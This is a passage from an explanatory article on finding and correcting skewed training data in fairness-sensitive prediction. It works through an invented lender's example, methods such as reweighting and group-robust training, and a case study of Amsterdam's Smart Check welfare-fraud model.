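The first part shrinks as n, the number of records, grows, but δ remains. In the Adult income data, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. With the full dataset the gap was about 6 percentage points, and judging by the curves, it would fall to about 4 with unlimited data. The gap in false positive rates was already about 8 points and would stay there. More records of the same kind would therefore narrow only the gap in false negative rates, although Chen and colleagues caution that δ is hard to estimate from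 a limited sample.

### Split the error into bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues also divide each group's error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Imagine training the same kind of model many times on different samples. Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with these inputs. Bias, in this narrow statistical sense, is the extra error of the models' typical prediction compared with that rule. Variance is the error that comes from individual models differing from the typical one. (For yes-or-no predictions variance can be negative, because a model that departs from a wrong typical prediction is right.)

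A model's error for each group is the sum of variance, bias and noise, so the gap in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in each. The remedy for a difference in variance is more records, for a difference in bias a more flexible model, and for a difference in noise better inputs.

This can mislead the lender. For example, a very simple model might give every B applicant the same score, learned from the 800 surviving records. Its error is the average squared difference between score and outcome.

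| Part of B's error | Tested on fresh applicants | Tested on the old file |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0900 | 0.1875 |
| Bias | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

On the old file, the whole problem looks like noise. An analyst would see twice as much of it in B as in A, where it is 0.09, and might spend money on better inputs. On fresh applicants the fault appears as bias, but a more flexible model would only reproduce the wrong default rate more closely. Ten times as many records from the same bank would reduce the variance, which is already negligible. Chen and colleagues' remedies assume that the training records come from the same population as the people the model will score. Their paper explicitly excludes problems with the data's origin and bias in past labels.

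The parts are also hard to measure. Retraining on resampled data gives a reasonable estimate of variance, but *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and bias depend on the best possible rule, which researchers usually don't know. In the Adult data, one method put the noise for men between 10% and 19%, while another put it at 4% or less, so at least one must be wrong.

It may be more practical to look for subgroups where the gap is unusually large. Among executives and managers in the Adult data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the inputs may explain male managers' salaries better than female managers' salaries. If so, dividing "manager" into more specific jobs could help.

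Another check is whether group membership still helps to predict the outcome once the model has all the other inputs. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) tried this on American census data. Membership improved predictions of public health coverage for nearly every racial and ethnic group, but improved predictions of income much less. The lender should run the check on the old file, where belonging to B would appear to be a strong sign of default, and again on fresh applicants. If membership predicts nothing among the fresh applicants, the fault lies in the old records.

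### Recheck a random sample of labels

To test for wrong labels, someone who can't see the original entry should recheck a random sample from each group, including both outcomes. If a clerk's mistakes explained B's default rate, 300 of the 500 recorded defaults would be false, and five picked at random would all be genuine only about 1% of the time. In fact every default the lender recorded is genuine, so rechecking a few dozen files would be enough to reject that explanation.

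Where rechecking is expensive, software can help decide where to look. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest and counts, for each group, how often the model's confident predictions differ from the labels. The paper treats the result as a rough indication, because a difference can also come from the model's own systematic errors.

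Indirect evidence about labels can be weak. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists were about equally uncertain about chest X-rays from each demographic group and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of its model's gaps. But radiologists could be equally confident about two groups and still be wrong more often about one.

Wrong labels in the test data also distort the gap itself. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied models that outline breast tumours on MRI scans, which do worse for younger women. They scored the overlap between the model's outline and a reference outline from 0 to 1, and tested several explanations in turn:

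| Experiment | Gap between oldest and youngest patients |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers in each age group, experts' outlines | 0.040 |
| The same model, tested against automatic outlines | 0.056 |
| Equal numbers of easy and hard cases in each age group | 0.036 |
| Trained on automatic outlines, tested against experts' | 0.066 |

Using equal numbers of younger and older patients did not remove the gap between them, and neither did balancing the hard cases. The researchers concluded that younger patients' tumours, which were 66% larger on average and more varied, are simply harder to outline. Testing against the automatic outlines inflated the measured gap by 40%, and training on them widened the true gap by 66%.

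That conclusion is plausible, but one result does not fit it well. When the researchers replaced some of the older patients' expert outlines with automatic ones in training, the gap rose to 0.057. They say this had no meaningful effect, although it is about as large as the inflation they emphasise. Ruling out explanations one by one also identifies the cause only if the true explanation is among those considered.

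### Compare with outcomes from outside the file

The fresh applicants' default rate has already ruled out a real difference between the groups. Their outcomes can also help to distinguish missing records from wrong labels when nobody can recheck the old paperwork. Deleting two thirds of the repayers triples the odds of default. Mislabelling one repayer in six turns a true risk p into p + (1 − p)/6. Both give an average of 25%, but they affect individual applicants differently:

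| True risk of a B applicant | Learned risk, repayers missing | Learned risk, repayers mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

If even the safest B applicants score at least 17%, wrong labels are the more likely cause. If their scores are only a few points too high, the lender should look for missing records. The comparison assumes that the deletions or mistakes were random within B and that the model can tell who belongs to B. The pattern would be less clear with weaker proxies for group membership.

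### How a diagnosis can fail

A correction can close the gap even if the sample didn't cause it. Counting each B repayer three times brings B's default rate back to 10% whether the repayers were deleted or mislabelled as defaulters. If they were mislabelled, though, an applicant with a true risk of 2% would still get a score of about 7%.

An automatic diagnosis can also fail without warning. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit on simulated patients whose gaps had known causes. The audit checked whether proxies were responsible by moving a list of proxy inputs towards another group's average and measuring the effect. It identified the cause correctly in all 144 controlled cases. With the wrong list of proxies, it missed all 48 cases in which the model's use of proxies was the cause, and its output gave no sign of the failure. A lender that left postcode off its list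 could miss its model's use of postcode as a proxy in the same way.

No single sign is conclusive, so the lender should look for several that point to the same cause. The table also includes one cause that lies in the model rather than the data.

| Signs | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The group's error falls as its share or number of records grows, and models trained on different samples disagree about its members | Too few records | Collect more records from the group |
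| The outcome rate in the file differs from the rate outside it, but rechecked labels are correct | Records missing by outcome | Recover or reweight the missing records |
| Rechecking finds more wrong labels in one group, or errors mostly in one direction | Wrong labels | Correct the labels or predict a better outcome |
| The group's error levels off however many records the model gets, and its scores are right on average but rank people poorly | Weaker inputs | Measure something more informative |
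| Outside data and rechecked labels both confirm the difference in outcomes | Different base rates | Keep the data and decide what fair treatment requires |
| The group's error on fresh cases falls when a more flexible model uses the same records | Model too simple | Use the more flexible model |

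## Correct the skew

The invented lender's best remedy is to restore the 1,200 missing repayers to its training data. If it can't, it must replace the missing facts with assumptions, and each successive remedy relies on assumptions that are harder to defend.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* groups remedies by when a developer applies them. Changing the data before training works with any kind of model but can destroy genuine patterns. Changing the training usually gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and changing the decisions afterwards avoids retraining. This grouping helps with planning, but the right choice for the lender depends mostly on the assumptions behind each remedy about the people missing from the data.

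### Recover the missing records

The smaller bank may have kept backups, and a credit register may list the deleted loans. The lender needs only a random sample of the 1,200. If it recovers 120 and counts each ten times, group B has 200 defaulters and the equivalent of 1,800 repayers, so its default rate is 10% again. This works even if the deleted customers differed from the customers whose records remained, because the 120 are a sample of the deleted ones. Refused loans have no outcome to recover, so the lender has to approve some applicants at random, as Monedo did.

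If the only problem is that a group has too few records, the lender has to decide whose records to collect next. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) compares collecting equal numbers from every subgroup with a method that estimates which additions would most raise average accuracy across subgroups. After 15 rounds of adding data, the guided method was more accurate for the worst-served subgroup in every dataset and set-up tested. The method is useful when the new records are sound, but more files from the smaller bank's archive would repeat the lender's fault.

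### Write new records

Wang and colleagues' *BRIDGE the Gap* studies a Californian science test in which about 60% of the smaller questions had ten or fewer top-scoring answers from English learners. Their method, BRIDGE, generates more of these answers by using a language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite the scientific content of a fluent student's top-scoring answer in the style of a real English learner's answer. A second model then discards results that don't read like a student's work.

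They tested BRIDGE on five questions with about 200,000 answers each. To imitate scarcity, they trained the scoring model on 1% of the training answers, which would include only about 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners. They then added 20 more from one of four sources, and ran each version ten times. The table shows how many percentage points the model added to the gap in top-score rates between fluent students and English learners, compared with the human markers' scores.

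| 20 added answers | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Real answers | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 1.70 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Copies of existing answers | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases of existing answers | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 2.23 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| BRIDGE | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

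Copies and paraphrases did little on average, probably because they repeat the same few students' answers. Nothing helped on question 4, including real answers. BRIDGE's reductions were statistically significant on questions with a larger original gap, such as 1 and 5, but not on question 3. BRIDGE's advantage over real answers is less convincing. Wang and colleagues suggest that its examples separate style from content more cleanly, but individual runs varied by up to about a point, so the advantage could be due to chance. Overall scoring accuracy hardly changed.

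BRIDGE assumes that an answer's content can be separated from its style, which is reasonable for short science answers but less so for essays. The same method would be risky for the lender. If it created synthetic group B repayers by giving group A's repayers postcodes from group B, it would assume that repayers in the two groups are alike, and it has no evidence of that.

### Undo a known selection

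If the lender can't recover any of the missing records but knows how they went missing, it can correct for the loss by weighting the records that remain. One in three of B's repayers is still in the data, so the lender counts each of those 600 three times. That makes 1,800 repayers and 200 defaulters, which returns B's default rate to 10% and its share of the data to 20%.

Alternatively, the lender can keep the old model and correct its scores. The missing records tripled B's odds of default in the data, so the lender divides those odds by three, which turns a score of 25% back into 10%. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) solve a closely related problem in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*. Developers often give a rare outcome extra weight in training, which distorts the scores. The paper recovers the true probabilities afterwards and tests the method on pneumonia detection.

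The lender's two corrections give the same result only if the model can distinguish B applicants from A applicants. In the postcode where 800 of the 1,000 applicants are from B, the old model gives everyone a predicted risk of 19.2%. Dividing the odds by three for the B applicants lowers their predicted risk to 7.4%, which is too low, and leaves the A applicants at 19.2%, which is too high. Retraining with the extra weight gives everyone there 10%. Retraining is therefore better here, unless the lender works out a separate factor for each postcode.

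If the retrained model ranks B applicants as well as it ranks A applicants, it should have the same error rates in both groups. For the 2,000 B applicants in the earlier test, that would mean:

| | Old model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers refused, out of 1,800 | 540 | 180 |
| Defaulters refused, out of 200 | 160 | 120 |
| Refusal rate | 35% | 15% |

The corrected model therefore approves loans for 360 more people who would repay and 40 more who would default. The old model rejected those 40 only because it was too strict with everyone in group B.

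Both corrections depend on the factor of three. If the lender thought that half of the repayers had survived and counted each one twice, B's default rate would be 14.3%. If it counted each one four times, the rate would be 7.7%. Both corrections also assume that the survivors resemble the deleted customers. If the smaller bank deleted its oldest files first, the oldest surviving files need larger weights. If it deleted every file from before a certain year, weighting cannot make up for the loss of those customers.

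Counting people three times doesn't add information, either. A common formula for the effective number of records is the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights:

2,000² / (200 × 1² + 600 × 3²) ≈ 714

B's default rate is therefore about as uncertain as if it came from 714 equally weighted records, although the weights add up to 2,000. If only 60 repayers had remained in the data, each would count 30 times and the effective number of records would be 74. One unusual customer could then noticeably change the model.

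### Force the recorded rates to match

Many developers use a reweighting method that requires no knowledge of what went missing. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call it reweighing. Each record gets the weight:

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

Each record's weight is the expected share of records with its group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. The lender's 8,800 records include 800 from group B and 1,000 defaults. If group and outcome were unrelated, group B would have 800 × 1,000 / 8,800, or about 91, defaulters. It has 200, so each gets a weight of 91 / 200, or about 0.45.

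| Records | Number in the file | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, defaulted | 800 | 909 | 1.14 |
| A, repaid | 7,200 | 7,091 | 0.98 |
| B, defaulted | 200 | 91 | 0.45 |
| B, repaid | 600 | 709 | 1.18 |

Both groups now have a default rate of 11.4%, so the lender refuses applicants from either group whose true risk is 17.8% or higher. This threshold is slightly too strict, but much better for B than the earlier 7.7%.

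The result is nearly right only because A and B truly default at the same rate. Suppose the file were complete and B's true default rate were 20%, or 400 out of 2,000. Reweighing would set both groups to 12%, so B's scores would average 8 points too low and the lender would approve many people who couldn't repay. Counting each B repayer three times recovers B's true rate if the lender is right about the deletions, whereas reweighing equalises the two groups' rates even when the true rates differ.

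The weights ensure only that group and outcome are unrelated in the training data. Holistic AI overstates their effect when it writes, in the documentation for its version of the method, that they ensure a model "free from discrimination". Amsterdam also reweighted the training data for its welfare model.

### Give a whole group more weight

Two other methods change how much each group counts in training. With R_g(f) as the average error of the rule f in group g, and k as the number of groups, they choose the rule that minimises:

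resampling: (1/k) × Σ R_g(f)

group-robust training: the largest R_g(f)

Resampling draws records so that every group appears equally often. Group-robust training, usually called group DRO, repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group currently has the largest error. Both can help when a group is scarce and its share matters for the task. But both assume the recorded outcomes are correct, which is dangerous for the lender. The table compares the methods for a very simple model that gives the same score to everyone it can't tell apart.

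| Correction | B's score if the model can identify B | Everyone's score if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 11.4% |
| Each B repayer counted three times | 10% | 10% |
| Reweighing | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Resampling to equal groups | 25% | 17.5% |
| Group-robust training | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, B looks like the worst-served group because its file contains so many defaults. Training therefore concentrates on B until every applicant scores 25%. The lender's threshold is 20%, so it refuses them all.

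Even with reliable records, balancing the wrong groups can be useless. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) begins with a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex, even after the data was balanced by sex. Other researchers later found that the model was treating chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that men and women had them at different rates.

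Alloula and colleagues recreated this in four datasets of images and text. In the training data, a shortcut such as a visible pacemaker predicted the right answer for 95% of one group and 80% of the other, but in the test data it did not predict the answer. Without correction, accuracy in the worse-served group was 70.5%. Balancing the data by group gave 69.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Balancing combinations of shortcut and outcome instead raised accuracy to 77.9% and halved the gap between the groups from 6.4 percentage points to 3.2.

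The comparison is a little unfair to balancing by group, because the two groups were already the same size. Still, it shows that the groups with the gap aren't necessarily the ones to balance. The two reweighting methods' results got worse only once more than 10% of the subgroup labels were wrong, and even then they were better than the results with no correction. This is mildly encouraging for auditors who have to guess people's groups.

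A finer approach is to learn a weight for each record. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) does this. It reports that average accuracy in the worst-served group across four datasets was one point higher than with a leading method that needs the same number of group labels.

### Why flexible models can ignore weights

Weights can have almost no effect on a very flexible model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights change a deep neural network early in training, but that the effect fades with each pass through the data if the network can separate the outcomes perfectly. An intuitive explanation is that a network that gets every training record right has almost no error left on any record, so multiplying those errors by weights changes little.

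*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes partial fixes. One is L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, making it harder to fit every record exactly. But its effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights, so a weight of three does not reliably give a record three times the influence. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual error measures rather than the size of the network. Under these measures, a record's error shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident about it. They show that weights keep their effect under measures where the error shrinks more slowly.

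The lender's logistic regression has only three inputs, so it can't memorise its 8,800 records, and the sample weights will work. A deep network can memorise its training data, so a hospital that trains one on X-rays should check, on cases the network hasn't seen, that the sample weights changed its scores by the intended amount.

### Set different thresholds

If the old model can identify B, the lender could also leave its scores alone and refuse B applicants only above 42.9%, the score the model gives a B applicant with a true risk of 20%. The decisions would then be right, but the lender would have to look up each applicant's group before deciding, and the law often forbids that. In the United States, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bar lenders from considering race or sex when they judge creditworthiness. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using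 different cut-off scores in job tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the EU, a court ruling that took effect in 2012 bars insurers from setting premiums by sex.

Counting the smaller bank's repayers three times mostly avoids this problem, because the weight depends on where a record came from and every new applicant faces the same rule. The law is less clear about methods that use a protected attribute in training but not in decisions, so a lender should get legal advice before using one.

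### Closing a gap by making people worse off

The old model refuses 10% of A's repayers and 30% of B's. The lender could close that gap by refusing another 1,440 of A's repayers, which would raise A's rate to 30%. The model would then be fair by that measure, but no B applicant would have gained anything.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developer flags more of the Black patients the system is unsure about, which finds more cancers but requires extra scans. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by switching some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but this leaves more cancers undetected and benefits no Black patients.

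Software tends to close the gap partly by making the better-served group worse off, because most fairness measures require the two groups' rates to be equal without specifying how high they should be. The developer then picks the most accurate model that passes. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, so lowering one group's rate a little and raising the other's a little loses less accuracy than raising one group's rate a lot. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each case, including one that used reweighing, the better-served group lost ground while the other gained. The toolkits' standard reports show only the gap, so a user wouldn't notice the loss.

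A larger comparison suggests that such trade-offs are normal for data in tables, like the lender's. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied eight correction methods to 32 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and model, running each 20 times. The share of people given the favourable prediction rose significantly for the disadvantaged group in 64% of the 256 results and fell significantly for the advantaged group in 52%. On average, reweighing raised this share from 34.8% to 38.5% for the disadvantaged group and lowered it from 48.9% to 44.6% for the advantaged one. Chen and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of images and text, where corrections often lowered performance for the better-served group without helping anyone.

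Chen and colleagues then applied the best method to the disadvantaged group alone. That group gained, the other lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. But this means treating people differently by group when making decisions, which brings back the legal problem. They also count any favourable prediction as a benefit, even a wrong one, though a loan does little good to someone who can't repay it.

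Levelling down has occurred in a working system too. After a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta changed how it delivers housing advertisements so that the people who see each one better match the race and sex of its eligible audience. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one with the new system and one without. The system reduced the racial imbalance, but advertisements using it reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of the six pairs advertising a hair product, both of the groups being compared saw less of the advertisement when the system was on. The versions in each pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference.

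Baumann had found the same effect in simulations. He prevented it by requiring the platform to show as many advertisements as before, which meant that at least one group always gained. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) proves that putting more weight on equality can raise the threshold for the better-off group, but putting more weight on the worse-off group's results never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. The lender could refuse no more than 10% of the repayers in any group, and it should report each group's refusal rate among repayers before and after the correction.

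### Delete or repair an input

The postcode accounts for 0.80 of the 1.10 gap in log-odds, but deleting it may not close the gap. The attribution describes the current model, and a new model trained on the same file can learn B's inflated default rate through other inputs.

Suppose the file also records each customer's branch. If everyone in the postcode with 800 B applicants uses the same branch, and nobody else does, the new model gives them the same 19.2% as before. If that branch also serves the postcode with 50 B applicants out of 1,000, the file contains 200 defaults among 1,490 records for the branch, and everyone in both postcodes gets 13.4%. The true figure is 10% in both, so the first postcode's scores improve, but the second's get worse, having been almost right at 10.3%. Deletion cannot restore the missing records of customers who repaid.

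Deleting an input can work when no other input carries the same information, as when Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxy from an income dataset. But the results are hard to predict. *FairSHAP* (2026) reports the effects of deleting the protected attribute from several standard datasets and retraining. In the COMPAS data, this narrowed the gap between men and women but widened the gap between racial groups.

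The paper's own method, also called FairSHAP, uses attributions to decide which training records to change. It matches each person with the most similar person in the other group who had the same outcome. It then measures how much the model's prediction for a person would change if only the protected attribute changed:

risk = | f(x, group 0) − f(x, group 1) |

Shapley values divide this risk among the person's inputs. If an input's share is at least 0.05, FairSHAP replaces that input's value with the matched person's value. The developer then retrains the model on the altered file. The table shows the percentage-point gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions.

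| Dataset and attribute | Original | Attribute deleted | FairSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 5.1 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, sex | 15.5 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 14.4 | 20.7 | 13.4 |
| Adult income, sex | 18.1 | 17.7 | 15.6 |
| Adult income, race | 10.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Credit card default, sex | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

FairSHAP changed at most 1.6% of the training values and never lowered accuracy by more than one point. The improvements are modest, and some are well within the variation between test runs. In the German credit data, the gap after FairSHAP varied by about 3.5 points from run to run, which is more than the gap itself. For race in COMPAS, the gap in true positive rates widened slightly.

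FairSHAP wouldn't help the lender. The lender's model doesn't use group membership, so the risk is zero for everybody and FairSHAP leaves the file unchanged. Adding the group as an input wouldn't solve the problem, because FairSHAP never changes outcomes and a quarter of B's records would still be defaults. FairSHAP might then also replace correct postcodes with false ones. Repairing inputs makes sense when the inputs are wrong, as with the misreported incomes in SHAP's simulation.

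### Restrict the model or don't use it

A developer can also keep a model but stop it from deciding the cases it handles badly. Remi, a tool by Akash and colleagues, turns the unfair decisions it finds into simple rules, such as a range of college rank combined with a range of experience. When a new applicant fits one of these rules, the system can change the decision or pass it to a person. In their simulated hiring program, this cut the number of applicants whose result depended on ethnicity from 2,250 to 2. In neural networks, it removed 40% to 70% of such decisions. Passing cases to a person helps only if that person decides better than the model, and loan officers' past decisions can themselves be a source of skew.

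If the lender can't find out how many B files are missing, it could drop all of the smaller bank's records and train on group A alone. B's average score would then be right if the inputs predict default the same way in both groups. The lender can check this on the new applicants it approved regardless of their scores. If it has no such applicants, or the check fails, it shouldn't use the model on B applicants. Many places prohibit lenders from running a separate process for one group, so the lender probably shouldn't use the model for anyone until enough new loans have been repaid or defaulted.

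## Test again in use: Amsterdam's welfare model

A correction can work on old cases and fail on new ones, so a corrected model needs to be tested again on new applicants. Amsterdam learned this with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that might contain serious errors. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later examined the model with the city's help. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the wider story. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real records and returned the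 totals.

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and that a larger share of them would have made real errors. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms.

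### How an explainable boosting machine works

Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. None was a protected attribute, and the city also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe with this formula:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

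E[y] is the predicted probability, and for a yes-or-no outcome g converts it to log-odds. β₀ is a starting value, and fⱼ is a curve showing how much each value of input j adds or subtracts. In a logistic regression these curves are all straight lines, but an EBM can learn other shapes, such as a risk that rises up to three addresses and then levels off.

The software builds the curves in many small steps. It adjusts one input's curve slightly to reduce the model's current errors, then moves on to the next input. After the last input, it returns to the first. Because each step is tiny, the order of the inputs hardly matters. The software can also add terms for pairs of inputs, and people can read each of these terms as a grid.

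Each finished curve works as a lookup table. Here is an invented applicant:

| Part of the score | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.10 |
| Three addresses on file | 0.45 |
| Earlier benefits | −0.20 |
| Few assets | 0.15 |
| The other 12 inputs together | 0.00 |
| Total | 0.30 |

Log-odds of 0.30 convert to a score of 0.57. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, so it would flag this applicant, and a caseworker could see that the addresses made the difference. SHAP has to estimate contributions like these for most flexible models, but an EBM adds them up to make its prediction, which is why Microsoft, which developed EBMs, calls their explanations exact.

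The EBM is readable with little loss of accuracy. On a standard income dataset, Nori and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.928 for the EBM, 0.907 for logistic regression, and 0.922 for XGBoost, a leading method that is much harder to read. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) used Swiss records to predict who would stay unemployed for a year, and the EBM was again close to XGBoost in accuracy.

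But a curve that is easy to see can still make no sense. In Räz's model, the curves for five inputs had sudden jumps that an expert judged to be artefacts, so Räz smoothed them, which slightly reduced accuracy. Räz trained each model on data from more than 160,000 people, while Amsterdam had 3,400 past investigations, so its curves were probably more prone to such jumps.

### What a score of 0.56 meant

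More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The city had outcomes only for people it had investigated, a problem known as selective labels. It also admitted that the labels left room for subjective judgement, so there may have been label bias too.

The earlier formula for missing records shows roughly how far this could inflate the scores. Suppose the true rate was 7%, exactly half of the training cases were positive, and selection depended only on the outcome. The true odds are then 7 to 93, or 0.075, and the odds in the training data are 1, so D is about 13.3. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27. Dividing by 13.3 gives odds of 0.096, or a risk of about 9%.

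On these assumptions, the model flagged people whose applications had a 91% chance of being in order. To flag only those more likely than not to have a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93. The real figure could be quite different, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and nobody had measured the true rate. Caseworkers also chose whom to investigate partly based on what they saw in the application, so no single correction would work for every applicant.

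### The first test

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
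| Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model flagged non-Dutch people at 1.7 times the rate of Dutch people. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants.

Dividing the last row by the second shows that 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch ones had applications that were in order. The other 60% and 47% supposedly deserved investigation, far more than 7%. Either these applications weren't representative of the usual ones, or the experts applied a much looser standard than the caseworkers.

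The invented lender's model was wrong more often when it refused B applicants, which fitted the finding that their scores were too high. In Amsterdam, flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often. A real difference in the rate of error-filled applications could therefore explain the higher false positive rate, but label bias could explain it equally well. If the experts were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, both the 60% and the model's apparent precision for that group are inflated.

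### The city's measure and its correction

Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the last row of the table. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, and considered the share of flags that are wrong too narrowly focused on efficiency. The chosen measure is also practical, because the city could calculate it without investigating anyone the model hadn't flagged.

The city's measure is weak because it includes people whose applications do have problems, who can't be wrongly flagged. It therefore equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing wrong. This makes a 1.7-fold gap in false positive rates appear as only a 1.3-fold gap. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure on its measure to 13.7% and nothing else had changed, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

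By the same measure, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

The city then reweighted its training data by Western and non-Western nationality, which nearly closed that gap on the old applications. The change didn't help men, and the gap between parents and non-parents grew. The city told reporters that its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also widened. Chouldechova's equation rules out full equality on several measures when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in arguing that reducing bias by one definition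 will always increase it by another.

### The pilot

The city used the reweighted model to score nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates this to between June and August 2023, though the city's own pages give April as the start. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing both earlier gaps.

Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, though the bias analysis was "inconclusive". A side-by-side comparison could have settled the disagreement, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model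 had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants.

### Why the errors changed direction

Reweighting can't fully explain the reversal, because the same reweighted model, run on the older applications, had treated Dutch and non-Dutch people about equally and had still wrongly flagged more men. Either something differed between the two tests or the reversal was chance.

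A low threshold would explain why the model flagged too many people, and Lighthouse Reports considers it the likely reason for the extra false positives. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. But a low threshold doesn't easily explain the reversal by nationality. If reweighting had equalised wrong flags at 14% of each group in the older data, the shares calculated above would give false positive rates of about 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. If few people in the pilot deserved investigation and those rates had stayed the same, non-Dutch applicants would again have received more wrong flags, but Dutch applicants received more.

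The older applications came from a period that included Covid lockdowns. People who applied in 2023 may have had different assets, housing or reasons for needing help, so weights that suited the earlier applicants could have been wrong for them.

The way flags were checked may have changed instead. In the first test, experts re-examined files with nothing at stake, whereas staff in the pilot were handling real cases. If staff confirmed flags on non-Dutch applicants more readily, fewer of those flags would count as wrong, and the model would seem to favour that group. The pilot's wrong flags fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' earlier ones had, which suggests that the checking played a part but could be a coincidence.

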